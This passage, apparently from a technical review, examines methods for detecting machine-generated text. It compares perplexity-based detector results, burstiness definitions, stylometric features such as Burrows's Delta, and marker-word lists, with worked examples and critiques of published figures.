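*AdaDetectGPT* also includes a rule for choosing the threshold. For long texts drawn from the scoring model, the score follows the standard normal distribution, so a threshold of −1.645 should miss about 5% of machine texts. But a school or journal needs to control false positives instead. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* points out that neither this method nor Fast-DetectGPT does so, and that both require the user to specify which model might have written the text. Teachers rarely know this when they suspect an essay.

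### Four tests from 2026

In tests published in 2026, AUROCs for scores based on word probabilities ranged from far below 0.5 to nearly 1. Three of these tests are easiest to compare side by side.

| Test | Score | Texts compared with human writing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Baidya and colleagues | Perplexity | Answers by ChatGPT and Mistral 7B | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Log-likelihood | News articles generated by six models | 0.74 to 0.97 |
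| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Log-likelihood | Human news articles polished by the same models | 0.30 to 0.58 |
| Adam and colleagues | Binoculars | Essays by four recent models | 0.835 |
| Adam and colleagues | Binoculars | Scientific abstracts by the same models | 0.400 |

Since GLTR, detectors have relied on machine text having lower perplexity than human text. Baidya and colleagues report the same pattern in text from modern models but present it as a reversal. They report that a rule expecting the opposite does worse than chance, and that turning the score around gives an AUROC of about 0.91. This correction uses the score in its usual direction and does not reflect a change in machine text.

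Their figures come from favourable conditions. The generators were GPT-3.5 and a small open model, and all the texts were answers to questions. Human and machine answers had similar lengths, which removes one confound. The ChatGPT dataset, HC3, may have another. If its human texts have stray spaces before punctuation, like the HC3 Plus sample described earlier, the spaces would make them look less predictable regardless of who wrote them.

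In Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests, the result depended mainly on what the model was asked to do. The table shows averages over the six generators on XSum.

| Score | Rewrite | Polish | Expand | Generate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Log-likelihood | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Log-rank | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Plain likelihood worked fairly well on articles that models generated outright. It was close to chance only on edited text, meaning human articles that a model had rewritten or polished. (Ebrahimi and colleagues give slightly higher averages for some tasks, apparently because they leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4o.) The edited articles did contain traces of the model, but an ordinary scoring model's probabilities were a poor way to find them. ReMoDetect, a detector built on a model that predicts which answers people prefer, had an average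 AUROC of 0.91 on the rewritten articles.

Adam and colleagues' test is the only one of the four that used text from assistants from late 2025. Each domain had 1,000 human texts and 250 texts from each of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. In results not shown in the table, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.55 on product reviews and 0.49 on reviews of scientific papers. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.73 on essays, 0.53 on abstracts and 0.42 on both kinds of review.

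These figures need some caution because GPTZero, which has a commercial interest in the result, chose both the test texts and the scoring models for its rivals. Its paper is also inconsistent about the data. An appendix, which may be left over from an earlier version, describes test sets with much older generators, including abstracts by Mistral models.

In the fourth test, La Cava and Tagarelli's, Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.8% of the human abstracts in RAID and missed 2.1% of the machine ones, which makes GPTZero's result for abstracts more striking. The two tests used different generators and different scoring models. RAID contains text from models from 2023 and earlier, and La Cava and Tagarelli describe Binoculars as using Falcon models, while GPTZero ran it with Llama 2. Running both pairs of scoring models on both sets of abstracts would show which difference matters more. Until someone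 does, good results on RAID are weak evidence of how Binoculars performs on recent assistants.

### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

An AUROC of 0.40 means that in 60% of pairs, the human text looked more machine-like than the machine text. The result for abstracts is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 1,000 texts of each kind, random variation around 0.5 is only about 0.013. The 0.49 for paper reviews is indistinguishable from guessing.

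Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60. This is legitimate when the score was backwards for every text, as in Baidya and colleagues' benchmark. In GPTZero's test, the correct direction depended on the domain, so reversing the score would raise the AUROC for abstracts to 0.60 but lower it for essays from 0.835 to 0.165. A builder could choose a direction for each domain, but would need separate training texts to make that choice and would need to know the domain of every new document.

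Adam and colleagues blame outdated scoring models, which could explain an AUROC of about 0.5, where the scores no longer separate the classes. Outdated models do not by themselves explain why human abstracts look *more* machine-like. Llama 2 may have memorised the human abstracts, since many sites republish abstracts and its training data may have included them. Another possibility is that scientists write abstracts to a formula, while recent assistants choose less common words. If memorisation is the cause, the reversal should shrink for human abstracts published after Llama 2's training, whereas it should persist if the cause is writing style.

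## Burstiness: what is counted and what it shows

"Burstiness" has several meanings. GPTZero uses it for the variation of perplexity over a document. Linguists had long used it for the way a word's occurrences cluster, and recent papers on detection also use it for variation in sentence length and unevenness in word counts. A text can score high on one of these measures and low on another, so the claim that human writing is "burstier" means little without a definition.

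### Words that come in clusters

Church and Gale, in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, a paper from 1995, compared "boycott" with "somewhat". Each word appeared about 1,000 times in 85,432 Associated Press stories. If a word's *f* occurrences fell at random across *D* stories, the number of stories containing it would be about

D × (1 − e^(−f/D)).

This gives 1,007 stories for "somewhat" and 1,003 for "boycott". The real figures were 979 and 676. A story about a boycott repeats the word, and most other stories never use it.

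Katz (1996), in *Distribution of content words and phrases in text and language modelling*, studied clustering within documents as well as across them. Sarkar, Garthwaite and De Roeck (2005), in *A Bayesian mixture model for term re-occurrence and burstiness*, estimated two average gaps before a word's next occurrence, one for when the word has not appeared recently and another for when it has. For "boycott" the gaps were 105,630 words and 111 words. For "the" they were 16.5 and 16.1, so seeing "the" barely helps predict when it will next appear. *Beyond word frequency* (2009) found bursts and lulls on a longer timescale in the words used in an online discussion group about evolution.

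Church and Gale attribute clustering to hidden variables such as topic, author, genre and style. A detector that uses clustering may therefore detect a text's topic rather than its author.

Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, proposed an index for any series of events, from emails to earthquakes. Their preprint compares the whole distribution of gaps with a random one. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, give the simpler form that became common, where μ is the mean gap and σ the standard deviation of the gaps:

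B = (σ − μ) ÷ (σ + μ)

B is −1 when all gaps are equal, about 0 when events fall at random, and close to 1 when long gaps separate dense bursts. Goh and Barabási use a separate coefficient, called memory, to measure whether short gaps tend to follow short gaps. They applied both measures to the gaps between repeated letters in *David Copperfield* and got values near 0 for both.

Kim and Jo showed that the maximum value of B is lower when there are few events. B cannot exceed 0.33 with 5 events, 0.50 with 10, or 0.82 with 100. Many words in an essay occur fewer than ten times, so a frequent word can score higher than a rare one merely because it is frequent. Kim and Jo offer a corrected index that accounts for the number of events.

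### The versions used in detection

Most papers on detection compute something else. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) uses the variance of sentence lengths, measured in tokens. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) uses the coefficient of variation of sentence lengths, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) uses the variance of the perplexities of a text's sentences. Shan and colleagues count how often each word occurs in a text and take the coefficient of variation of those counts, which is high when a few words occur much more often than the rest.

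Two invented passages show how far these measures can diverge. Both have five sentences and 80 words, so the mean sentence length is 16. The first has sentences of 6, 31, 12, 4 and 27 words:

> The ferry stopped running in March. The council had promised a replacement before the summer, but the only bidder withdrew when it learned how much the pier would cost to repair and who would have to pay. Islanders take a private boat or wait for the weekly cargo ship. Some have moved away. The school, which had forty pupils when the ferry was running, has nineteen today, and its head teacher doubts that it will open again after the holidays.

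The other has sentences of 15, 17, 16, 18 and 14 words:

> The ferry stopped running in March, and the council has not yet found a replacement. The only bidder, Mr. Hale, withdrew after learning how much it would cost to repair the pier. Islanders now take a private boat or wait for the cargo ship that calls on Saturdays. Some families have moved away, and the school has nineteen pupils instead of the forty it had before. Its head teacher doubts that it will open again after the long summer holidays.

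In the uneven passage, the sentence lengths differ from the mean of 16 by −10, 15, −4, −12 and 11. Their squares add up to 606, so the variance is 606 ÷ 5 = 121.2, the standard deviation is 11.0, and the coefficient of variation is 11.0 ÷ 16 = 0.69. The same steps give 0.09 for the even passage.

| Measure | Uneven passage | Even passage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Variance of sentence length | 121.2 | 2.0 |
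| Coefficient of variation of sentence length | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Coefficient of variation of word counts | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The passages differ greatly in sentence length, but their word counts are almost equally uneven. Shan and colleagues' measure does not depend on where sentences end.

The figures in the table do not depend on the order of the sentences, but a measure of the gaps between occurrences of a word can. "Ferry" is the 2nd and the 62nd word of the uneven passage, a gap of 60 words. Moving the last sentence to second place reduces the gap to 13. If the passage is treated as a loop, as in Kim and Jo's main calculation, this move raises B from −0.33 to −0.19. B cannot rise above 0 here, however close the occurrences are, because there are only two.

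### Evidence on sentence length

There is little evidence that sentence-length variation separates human from machine text. *The Necessity of Imperfection* (2025) reports a mean sentence length of 23.65 words and a standard deviation of 10.41 for 155 samples from current models, which gives a coefficient of variation of 0.44. It presents this as the regularity typical of language models but has no human group for comparison. The coefficient falls between those of the two ferry passages.

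Kristanto and colleagues feed the variance of sentence lengths and four other features into a classifier, then combine that classifier with two other detectors. The whole system was 94.2% accurate. The feature-based classifier typically received about 15% of the weight, and sentence-length variance was only one of its five features, so the system's accuracy is little evidence of how useful burstiness is.

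*SenFlow* (2026) measured average sentence length in documents that contain both human and machine sentences. DeepSeek's sentences were 52% shorter than the surrounding human prose in medical abstracts from PubMed and 46% shorter in news articles from XSum. Mixing the two could make a document look more bursty. Suppose half the sentences are human, with 24 words each, and half are DeepSeek's, with 12 words each. The coefficient of variation of sentence length is 0 within each half but 0.33 across the whole document. A rule that treats high variation as a sign of human writing would then rate the mixed document as more likely to be human than a purely human one.

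### Evidence on perplexity between sentences

*A Metric-Driven Evaluation of Rephrased and Generated Texts*, by Antipova and Horban, directly compares variation in perplexity between 500 human abstracts and machine-written ones. Two models, Phi-3 Mini (a small text model) and IDEFICS-9B (which also accepts images), wrote new abstracts from the titles and rephrased the originals. GPT-2 was the scoring model.

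| Text | Mean perplexity | Mean burstiness (standard deviation) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human abstracts | 48.0 | 5.82 (2.66) |
| Generated by Phi-3 Mini | 24.7 | 2.25 (1.29) |
| Generated by IDEFICS-9B | 17.5 | 1.79 (1.28) |
| Edited by Phi-3 Mini | 46.5 | 2.20 (1.38) |
| Edited by IDEFICS-9B | 44.6 | 4.22 (2.41) |

The gap in burstiness between human and generated abstracts is large, about 1.7 times the typical spread within a group for Phi-3 Mini and 1.9 times for IDEFICS-9B. The abstracts that Phi-3 Mini edited had an average perplexity close to the human figure, but their burstiness was as low as that of fully generated text. This contradicts Antipova and Horban's summary, which calls the rephrased texts practically indistinguishable from the originals on both measures. That description fits IDEFICS-9B's edits better, probably because the model copied most of the original wording.

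These numbers are limited evidence about ordinary chatbot text, which is less predictable and often longer. Both models ran at a temperature of 0, always choosing the likeliest token, and stopped after at most 128 tokens. The variance also depends on the average perplexity. Sentences with perplexities of 20, 40 and 60 have a variance of 267, while 10, 20 and 30 have a variance of 67, although the proportions are the same. Some of the gap may therefore repeat what perplexity already measures. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would remove this effect.

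The published values also look too small for the stated formula. A variance of 5.82 means a sentence's perplexity typically differs from its abstract's mean by only about 2.4. The perplexity of whole abstracts had a standard deviation of 18.6, and single sentences should vary at least as much. The published values may therefore come from a different calculation.

Variance also doesn't show whether predictability rises and falls at regular intervals. *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language* (2025) looked for such cycles in surprisal and found stronger ones in machine text than in human text, in both English and Chinese. It suggests repeated phrases as a possible cause. If repetition is the cause, the cycles may be weaker in text from models that repeat themselves less.

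### Evidence on word counts and clustering

Shan and colleagues' version of burstiness has the most detailed evidence. It ranked third in importance among the 14 features in their classifier for all domains and generators together. They measured importance by shuffling a feature's values among the training texts, retraining, and recording how much accuracy fell. Shuffling burstiness lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on stories, 7 on Reddit answers, 5 on Wikipedia articles, and not at all on scientific abstracts or how-to articles.

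The loss varied just as much between generators. It was 19 points for GPT-OSS 120B, 7 for Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, and 3 or less for the other five models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the hardest of the eight to detect, burstiness was the most useful feature, while the type-token ratio contributed nothing. In the smaller test with proprietary models, burstiness ranked third for Gemini 3 Flash and fifth for GPT-5.4 mini. A builder who tested only on Qwen 7B or on abstracts would have discarded the feature.

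The classifier's coefficients don't establish whether machine text has higher burstiness than human text on average. In all 13 runs that left out one domain or generator, higher burstiness pushed the classifier towards "machine", the reverse of the popular claim. Shan and colleagues conclude that machine text tends to have higher values. But each coefficient gives the effect of one feature while the others stay fixed, and burstiness overlaps with the type-token ratio. A text that repeats few words has a high ratio and usually low burstiness on this measure. Burstiness could therefore have a positive coefficient even if its average is lower in machine text.

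Edits that change the amount of content affect this measure too. When Shan and colleagues asked models to add detail to human texts, burstiness rose by 0.74 standard deviations of the change. Asking for concision lowered it by 0.41, and the other six kinds of edit moved it by 0.11 or less. Length probably explains part of this, because a longer text repeats "the" many more times while most of its new words still occur once or twice.

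The closest evidence on clustering comes from Kendro and colleagues, who scored how much each essay repeats words close together. Human essays averaged 16.39 and ChatGPT essays 6.87, a difference about 2.7 times the spread within the groups. All the essays were written in response to the same question, so the topic cannot explain the difference. The ChatGPT essays were longer, at 466 words against 273, which may affect the comparison. The result supports the popular claim that human writing is burstier, but only for word repetition, not for sentence length or perplexity.

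### What else changes the figure

Genre affects sentence length, whether a person or a model writes the text. Fiction can set one-word lines of dialogue beside long descriptions, while instructions often consist of short commands. House style also affects sentence length, since an editor may break up long sentences. In a short text, the coefficient of variation is sensitive to small changes, as edits to the ferry passages show.

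| Change | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uneven passage: full stops replace the commas before "but" and "and its" | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Even passage: the software ends a sentence after "Mr." | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Even passage: the software counts a two-word heading as a sentence | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Even passage: a list without full stops becomes one sentence | 0.09 | 0 |

It is easy to split a sentence wrongly after "Mr." *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and models judge literary style, estimated sentence counts by splitting at every full stop, exclamation mark and question mark. This method is adequate for a rough count, but one false break more than triples the even passage's coefficient.

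Chat assistants often add headings, and counting these as sentences can make machine text look more varied than human text even when its prose is not.

### Reporting a burstiness figure

*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) lists six burstiness features under labels such as "burst_fano" and "burst_memory", but gives no formulas. "Fano" probably refers to variance divided by the mean, but a reader cannot tell what the software counted. The paper puts a measure of sentence-length variance in a different category and reports no separate result for burstiness.

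To make a figure reproducible, a report has to state:

- The quantity and its formula. Dividing the squared differences by 4 instead of 5, as many statistics programs do by default, changes the uneven passage's coefficient from 0.69 to 0.77.
- What counts as a word. Shan and colleagues include punctuation marks, which would raise the uneven passage's word-count figure from 0.82 to 0.85.
- The software that split the sentences, its version, and what it did with headings, lists and abbreviations.
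- The length of the texts and the minimum number of sentences. A text with one sentence has no variation to measure.
- For perplexity, the scoring model, and whether it scored each sentence alone or with the preceding text as context.
- For gaps, which words the software tracked and how it treated the stretches before the first occurrence and after the last.

Publishing the code with a short test passage and its expected value lets other builders check that they are computing the same thing.

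## Stylometric features: vocabulary, grammar and punctuation

A stylometric feature is a countable property of a text's style, such as the burstiness of its sentence lengths or word counts. Computing one requires software that splits the text into words and sentences and, for some features, analyses the grammar, but it does not require a scoring model.

### The main families of features

One sentence is enough to show how most of these features work:

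> The baker opened the shop at six, but nobody came, so the baker closed the shop.

It has 16 words, 11 of them different.

| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity (type-token ratio) | Different words ÷ all words | 11 ÷ 16 = 0.69 |
| Lexical density | Content words ÷ all words | 9 ÷ 16 = 0.56 |
| Rate of a function word | Occurrences of "the" per 100 words | 25 |
| Word n-grams | Sequences of *n* neighbouring words | "the baker" and "the shop", twice each |
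| Character n-grams | Sequences of *n* characters | "bak", "ake" and "ker" in "baker" |
| Parts of speech | Nouns ÷ all words | 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25 |
| Punctuation | Marks ÷ all words | 3 ÷ 16 = 0.19 |
| Readability (Gunning Fog) | 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables) | 0.4 × (16 + 6.25) = 8.9 |
| Word-frequency entropy | Explained below | 3.25 bits |

Function words such as "the", "at", "but" and "so" serve a grammatical role, while content words convey what a sentence is about. The table treats "nobody" as a content word because Shan and colleagues count any word missing from a standard list of common words as one. A grammarian would call it a pronoun, and counting it as a function word would lower the lexical density to 0.50.

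Function words depend less on topic than content words do, which is why Mosteller and Wallace preferred them for the Federalist Papers. Word n-grams can capture topic, as "the baker" mostly does, or style, as a stock phrase can. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted "one of the most" 2,787 times in its machine texts and 870 times in its human texts. Such counts are comparable only between collections of similar size, so detectors normally use rates.

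Parse depth measures how deeply a sentence nests its parts. A parser links each word to the word it depends on. In "The baker opened the shop", the second "the" depends on "shop", which depends on "opened", so the depth is 2. In "The baker opened the shop that her aunt left", the chain runs from "her" through "aunt", "left" and "shop" to "opened", and the depth is 4.

The Gunning Fog score estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text. It counts "nobody" as a difficult word because the word has three syllables, so the score measures the length of words and sentences more than real difficulty.

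Word-frequency entropy measures how evenly a text uses the words in its vocabulary. For each different word, the software multiplies the word's share of the text, *p*, by −log₂ *p*, and adds the results. "The" makes up a quarter of the example and contributes 0.5 bits. "Baker" and "shop" contribute 0.375 bits each, and the eight words that occur once contribute 0.25 bits each, for a total of 3.25 bits. If all 16 words were different, the entropy would be 4 bits. Like the type-token ratio, entropy changes with text length even when the style stays the same.

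### Burrows's Delta

Delta, which Burrows introduced in 2002 for attributing texts to authors, combines the rates of many common words into one distance between two texts:

1. Find the most frequent words in the whole collection.
2. Calculate each word's rate in every text.
3. Convert each rate to a z-score by subtracting the word's average rate in the collection and dividing by its standard deviation.
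4. Average the absolute differences between the two texts' z-scores.

This invented example uses three words to compare a disputed text with one by a person and one by a model. The rates are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Person's text | Model's text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 (1) | 65 (0.5) | 50 (−1) |
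| of | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1) | 30 (0) | 40 (2) |
| but | 5 | 2 | 8 (1.5) | 6 (0.5) | 3 (−1) |

The disputed text's distance from the person's text is (0.5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.83, and its distance from the model's text is (2 + 3 + 2.5) ÷ 3 = 2.5, so its style is closer to the person's. Without z-scores, "the" would dominate the result because its rate varies by tens, while the rate of "but" varies by only a few.

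Cosine Delta replaces the last step by treating each text's z-scores as an arrow and measuring the angle between two arrows. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The distances in the example become 0.14 and 1.89. A text with z-scores of 2, −2 and 3 would be at distance 0 from the disputed text, because it departs from the average in the same way, only twice as strongly.

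In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025) applied both versions to Russian diaries, using three human-written sets and eight machine-written ones. For four of the machine sets, they showed a model two entries by the writer Mikhail Prishvin and asked for another. They produced the other four with models trained further on real diaries. They cut each set to 6,000 tokens, calculated the distances between sets from the 1,000 most frequent words or word sequences, and grouped the sets with a clustering program.

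Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya compared these groups with the true ones using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping. Classic Delta with single words scored 0.53, cosine Delta with single words 0.12, and cosine Delta with trigrams (sequences of three words) 0.70. They think that trigrams capture connecting phrases, such as the Russian for "about the fact that", which are hard for models to reproduce.

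With only eleven sets to group, one misplaced set can change the index considerably. They also report no score for trigrams with the classic distance, so the benefit could come from the trigrams alone. The neural classifier they used for comparison scored 0.28, but it had to label single diary entries, which is harder than grouping samples of 6,000 tokens. The method may be useful for deciding whether a whole archive or account resembles machine text, but the experiment does not show that it works on a single essay.

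### Fourteen features, eight generators and five domains

Shan and colleagues ran the largest of these tests of stylometric features. They collected 4,998 human texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories, and 39,916 machine texts from eight open models in the same five domains. They also had three of the models edit human texts, which produced 273,420 edited texts.

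They computed 14 features for every text:

- for vocabulary and length, the type-token ratio, lexical density, share of words over six letters, number of words, number of sentences and average sentence length;
- for characters, the shares of vowels, consonants and punctuation marks;
- for grammar, the greatest parse depth;
- for word counts, entropy and burstiness;
- for readability, Gunning Fog and a similar formula called Linsear Write.

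A logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results, separated human from machine text with 91.7% accuracy across all domains and generators. The average machine text was about two standard deviations above the human average in type-token ratio and one above in entropy. Shan and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each domain and each generator. Type-token ratio was among the five most useful features in 13 of the 14 classifiers, including the overall one, and entropy was among them in 12.

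These rankings don't show that some features were far more useful than others. On Reddit answers, scrambling lexical density lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points and scrambling the type-token ratio lowered it by 9. On scientific abstracts, which the models had rephrased from human originals, entropy contributed nothing.

The low accuracy for GPT-OSS 120B (79.45%) came from one classifier covering all five domains. Classifiers trained on a single domain averaged 90% on this generator, ranging from 84% on abstracts to 96% on stories. Differences between domains may therefore have hidden some of the differences in authorship. A detector could use single-domain classifiers only if it knew the domain of each new text.

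High lexical diversity is not always a sign of machine text either, as the conflicting studies of student essays showed. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared peer reviews of scientific papers and found an average type-token ratio of 0.73 for people and 0.57 to 0.70 for twelve models. The models' reviews were longer, which lowers the ratio. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* used MTLD, which depends less on length, and found the opposite in one group of creative texts, with averages of 191 for models and 97 for people. A builder should use texts like those the detector will receive to learn whether machine text is more or less diverse than human text.

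### Why edited text can escape the same features

For the editing experiment, Shan and colleagues used 31 instructions of eight kinds, from correcting grammar to adding detail. They measured how each feature changed from the human original to the edited version, then divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. On this scale, editing raised the type-token ratio slightly, by 0.24, and lowered entropy by 0.28. Generated texts had higher values than human texts for both features.

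Shan and colleagues' overall figures for entropy and lexical density are hard to reconcile with their breakdown by kind of instruction. Requests for concision lowered entropy by 0.61, requests for detail raised it by 0.47, and the other six kinds changed it by 0.17 or less. These changes average close to zero, but the reported overall fall is 0.28. The figure for lexical density is probably an error. They report a fall of 3.10 and call it the main effect of editing, but density rose for seven of the eight kinds of instruction and fell by 0.01 for the other.

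The detection results give clearer evidence that editing and generation differ. A classifier trained on human and generated text flagged as generated only 8.5% of the lightly edited texts (edit ratio up to 0.2) and 32.4% of the heavily edited ones (0.6 to 0.8).

Training on edited text helped less than one might expect. The table compares AUROCs for classifiers using the 14 features with those for EditLens, a neural detector designed to measure how much a model has edited a text.

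| Texts to separate | 14 features | EditLens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human and generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Edited and generated | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human and edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

At a false positive rate of 5%, the features caught 34% of edited texts and EditLens caught 91%. The training and test sets both contained edited versions of the same 20 human originals, so the classifiers' AUROCs for edited text may be too high. The classifier for edited and generated text still correctly labelled 92% to 94% of the versions of the other 980 originals.

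EditLens takes the words themselves as input, while none of the 14 features records which words a text uses. This may explain EditLens's advantage on edited text, where "notably" appeared 27 times as often as in the human texts and "consequently" 21 times as often.

### Short samples and nearly perfect scores

In 2023, Desaire and colleagues reported that a few simple features could distinguish scientists' academic writing from ChatGPT's with more than 99% accuracy. Their human texts came from a single journal and their machine texts from a single generator, so the result is weak evidence about other journals or models.

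Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, compared the openings of 2,424 Wikipedia articles with descriptions of the same subjects by six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. The texts were about ten sentences long, and all texts on the same subject were kept in the same split. A classifier using 195 named features of style separated GPT-4's texts from Wikipedia's with 94% accuracy, and another using the rates of words, short word sequences and grammatical patterns reached 98%.

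Some of this separation probably came from the task. The models received only the subject's name, and the Wikipedia texts contained more dates and proper nouns. Llama 2, Orca and Falcon also wrote about seven sentences on average instead of the requested ten, and the classifiers separated their texts from Wikipedia's almost perfectly. GPT-4 and Llama 3, which kept close to that length, were the hardest to detect. Other clues, including GPT-4's frequent use of "significant", "notable" and "despite", look more like style.

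GPT-4's grammar was also more uniform than Wikipedia's, but many people wrote the Wikipedia texts. A comparison with one human writer might show a smaller difference.

Przystalski and colleagues left punctuation out of the second set of features because it reflected how they had prepared the Wikipedia texts. They also removed features based on stray spaces, which Llama 2 often produced.

They then left each generator out of training in turn. The classifier still caught 88.2% of GPT-4's texts, 94.1% of Llama 3's and at least 99.6% of those from each of the other four. The features had given near-perfect accuracy on encyclopedia entries, but they did much worse on other kinds of writing. In a public competition, the training texts were tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, and the test texts were news and reviews. Classifiers using the two sets of features had macro F1 scores of 0.48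 and 0.54, below the 0.66 of the competition's simple baseline.

### Grammar and the effect of post-training

To make human and machine texts easier to compare, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, split each human text into two passages of about 500 words. They gave a model the first passage, asked it to continue in the same style, and compared its continuation with the real second passage. The texts ranged from academic articles to film scripts, and the models were two versions of GPT-4o, two Llama 3 base models and the post-trained versions of those two.

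One study compared text by GPT-4o and by people on 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe differences between kinds of text. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalisations 2.1 times as often as people did. These are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". It used the passive without a named agent, as in "the window was broken", about half as often.

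The two Llama base models used most features at rates close to human rates, while their post-trained versions showed many of the same stylistic patterns as GPT-4o. Because the base and post-trained versions share their initial training, this comparison is good evidence that post-training causes much of the difference from human style. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

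A ratio such as 5.3 does not show how much a feature normally varies in human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* accounts for this variation by comparing the difference between human and machine passages with the differences between consecutive human passages. Even a large ratio for a rare construction may fall within normal human variation.

Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers to separate human text from one model's text. The classifiers were typically 93% to 98% accurate, even when trained on one collection and tested on another, but both collections used the same generators and the same kind of prompt. Accuracy fell sharply on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, where classifiers trained on text from the Llama base models did no better than guessing.

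Part-of-speech differences between human and machine text also vary from study to study. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, which tested older models such as Falcon and Mistral, found more pronouns in machine news and more nouns and adjectives in human news. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found the reverse with newer models. Essays that people wrote with these models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays that people wrote alone. The studies differ in domain, generator and people's role in the writing, and any of these could explain the reversal. A rule that treats frequent pronouns as a sign of human writing would have failed on the news text in the first study.

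*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reached an AUROC of only 0.65 on scientific writing with a regression on linguistic features. Scientific prose is already formal and full of nouns, so the habits that make models conspicuous in fiction or conversation may stand out less.

### How researchers find favoured words

Words that models overuse, such as "delve", are the best-known stylometric clue. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, found such words without collecting any machine text. They used 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share in 2024:

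expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × rise from 2021 to 2022

They counted a fall between 2021 and 2022 as no change. If a word appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022, its expected share in 2024 would be 13%. If its actual share were 18%, the excess would be 5 percentage points.

Kobak and colleagues identified 379 style words that appeared in more abstracts than expected in 2024, two thirds of them verbs. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected and "underscores" in 13.8 times as many. For "potential", a more common word, the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. By contrast, the words that became unusually frequent during the COVID-19 pandemic were nearly all about its subject matter, such as "respiratory".

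If models caused the whole excess for "potential", they must have processed at least 5.2% of the abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised this minimum by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. Ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4%, and a separate group of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%. Their final estimate is that models processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The true share could be higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words. It could also be somewhat lower if people adopted the words in their own writing, because the method cannot distinguish this from model use.

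### Why a word list ages

Publishing a list of words typical of machine-generated text changes how people write. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked word frequencies in nearly 1.3 million abstracts of scientific preprints. "Delve" and "intricate" became less frequent from April 2024, soon after researchers had named them as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", which had attracted less attention, kept becoming more frequent. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors began avoiding the words that had been named while still using models. They doubt that a new model caused the drop, because GPT-4o came out only in May and its effect on published abstracts would have taken longer to appear.

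Generators also differ in which words they overuse. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. The post-trained Llama 3 70B used "camaraderie" only 24 times as often as people did, and its most overused word was "unease". A word list made from one model's output can therefore miss text from another. A list can also include words that are frequent only because of how the data was collected. "Continuation" ranked high for the Llama models because some answers began with a line introducing the continuation of the text.

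A newer example is "rather than", a phrase that few readers would have noticed on its own and that a 2024 list built around "delve" would not have included. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted it in papers on language technology. Its rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.993 in 2026, and was higher still in papers they generated with GPT models.

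The best marker words also depend on the field. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found "delve" more often in the arts, social sciences and business, and "underscore" more often in science and engineering. Builders who use marker words need to derive them from recent texts in the detector's domain, and do so again as generators and writers change.

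### Why a trend does not identify one author

Suppose a word would normally appear in 200 of every 1,000 abstracts and now appears in 250. The increase is good evidence that something has changed, but the word alone doesn't distinguish the 50 extra abstracts from the other 200. A detector that flagged every abstract with the word could be wrong four times out of five.

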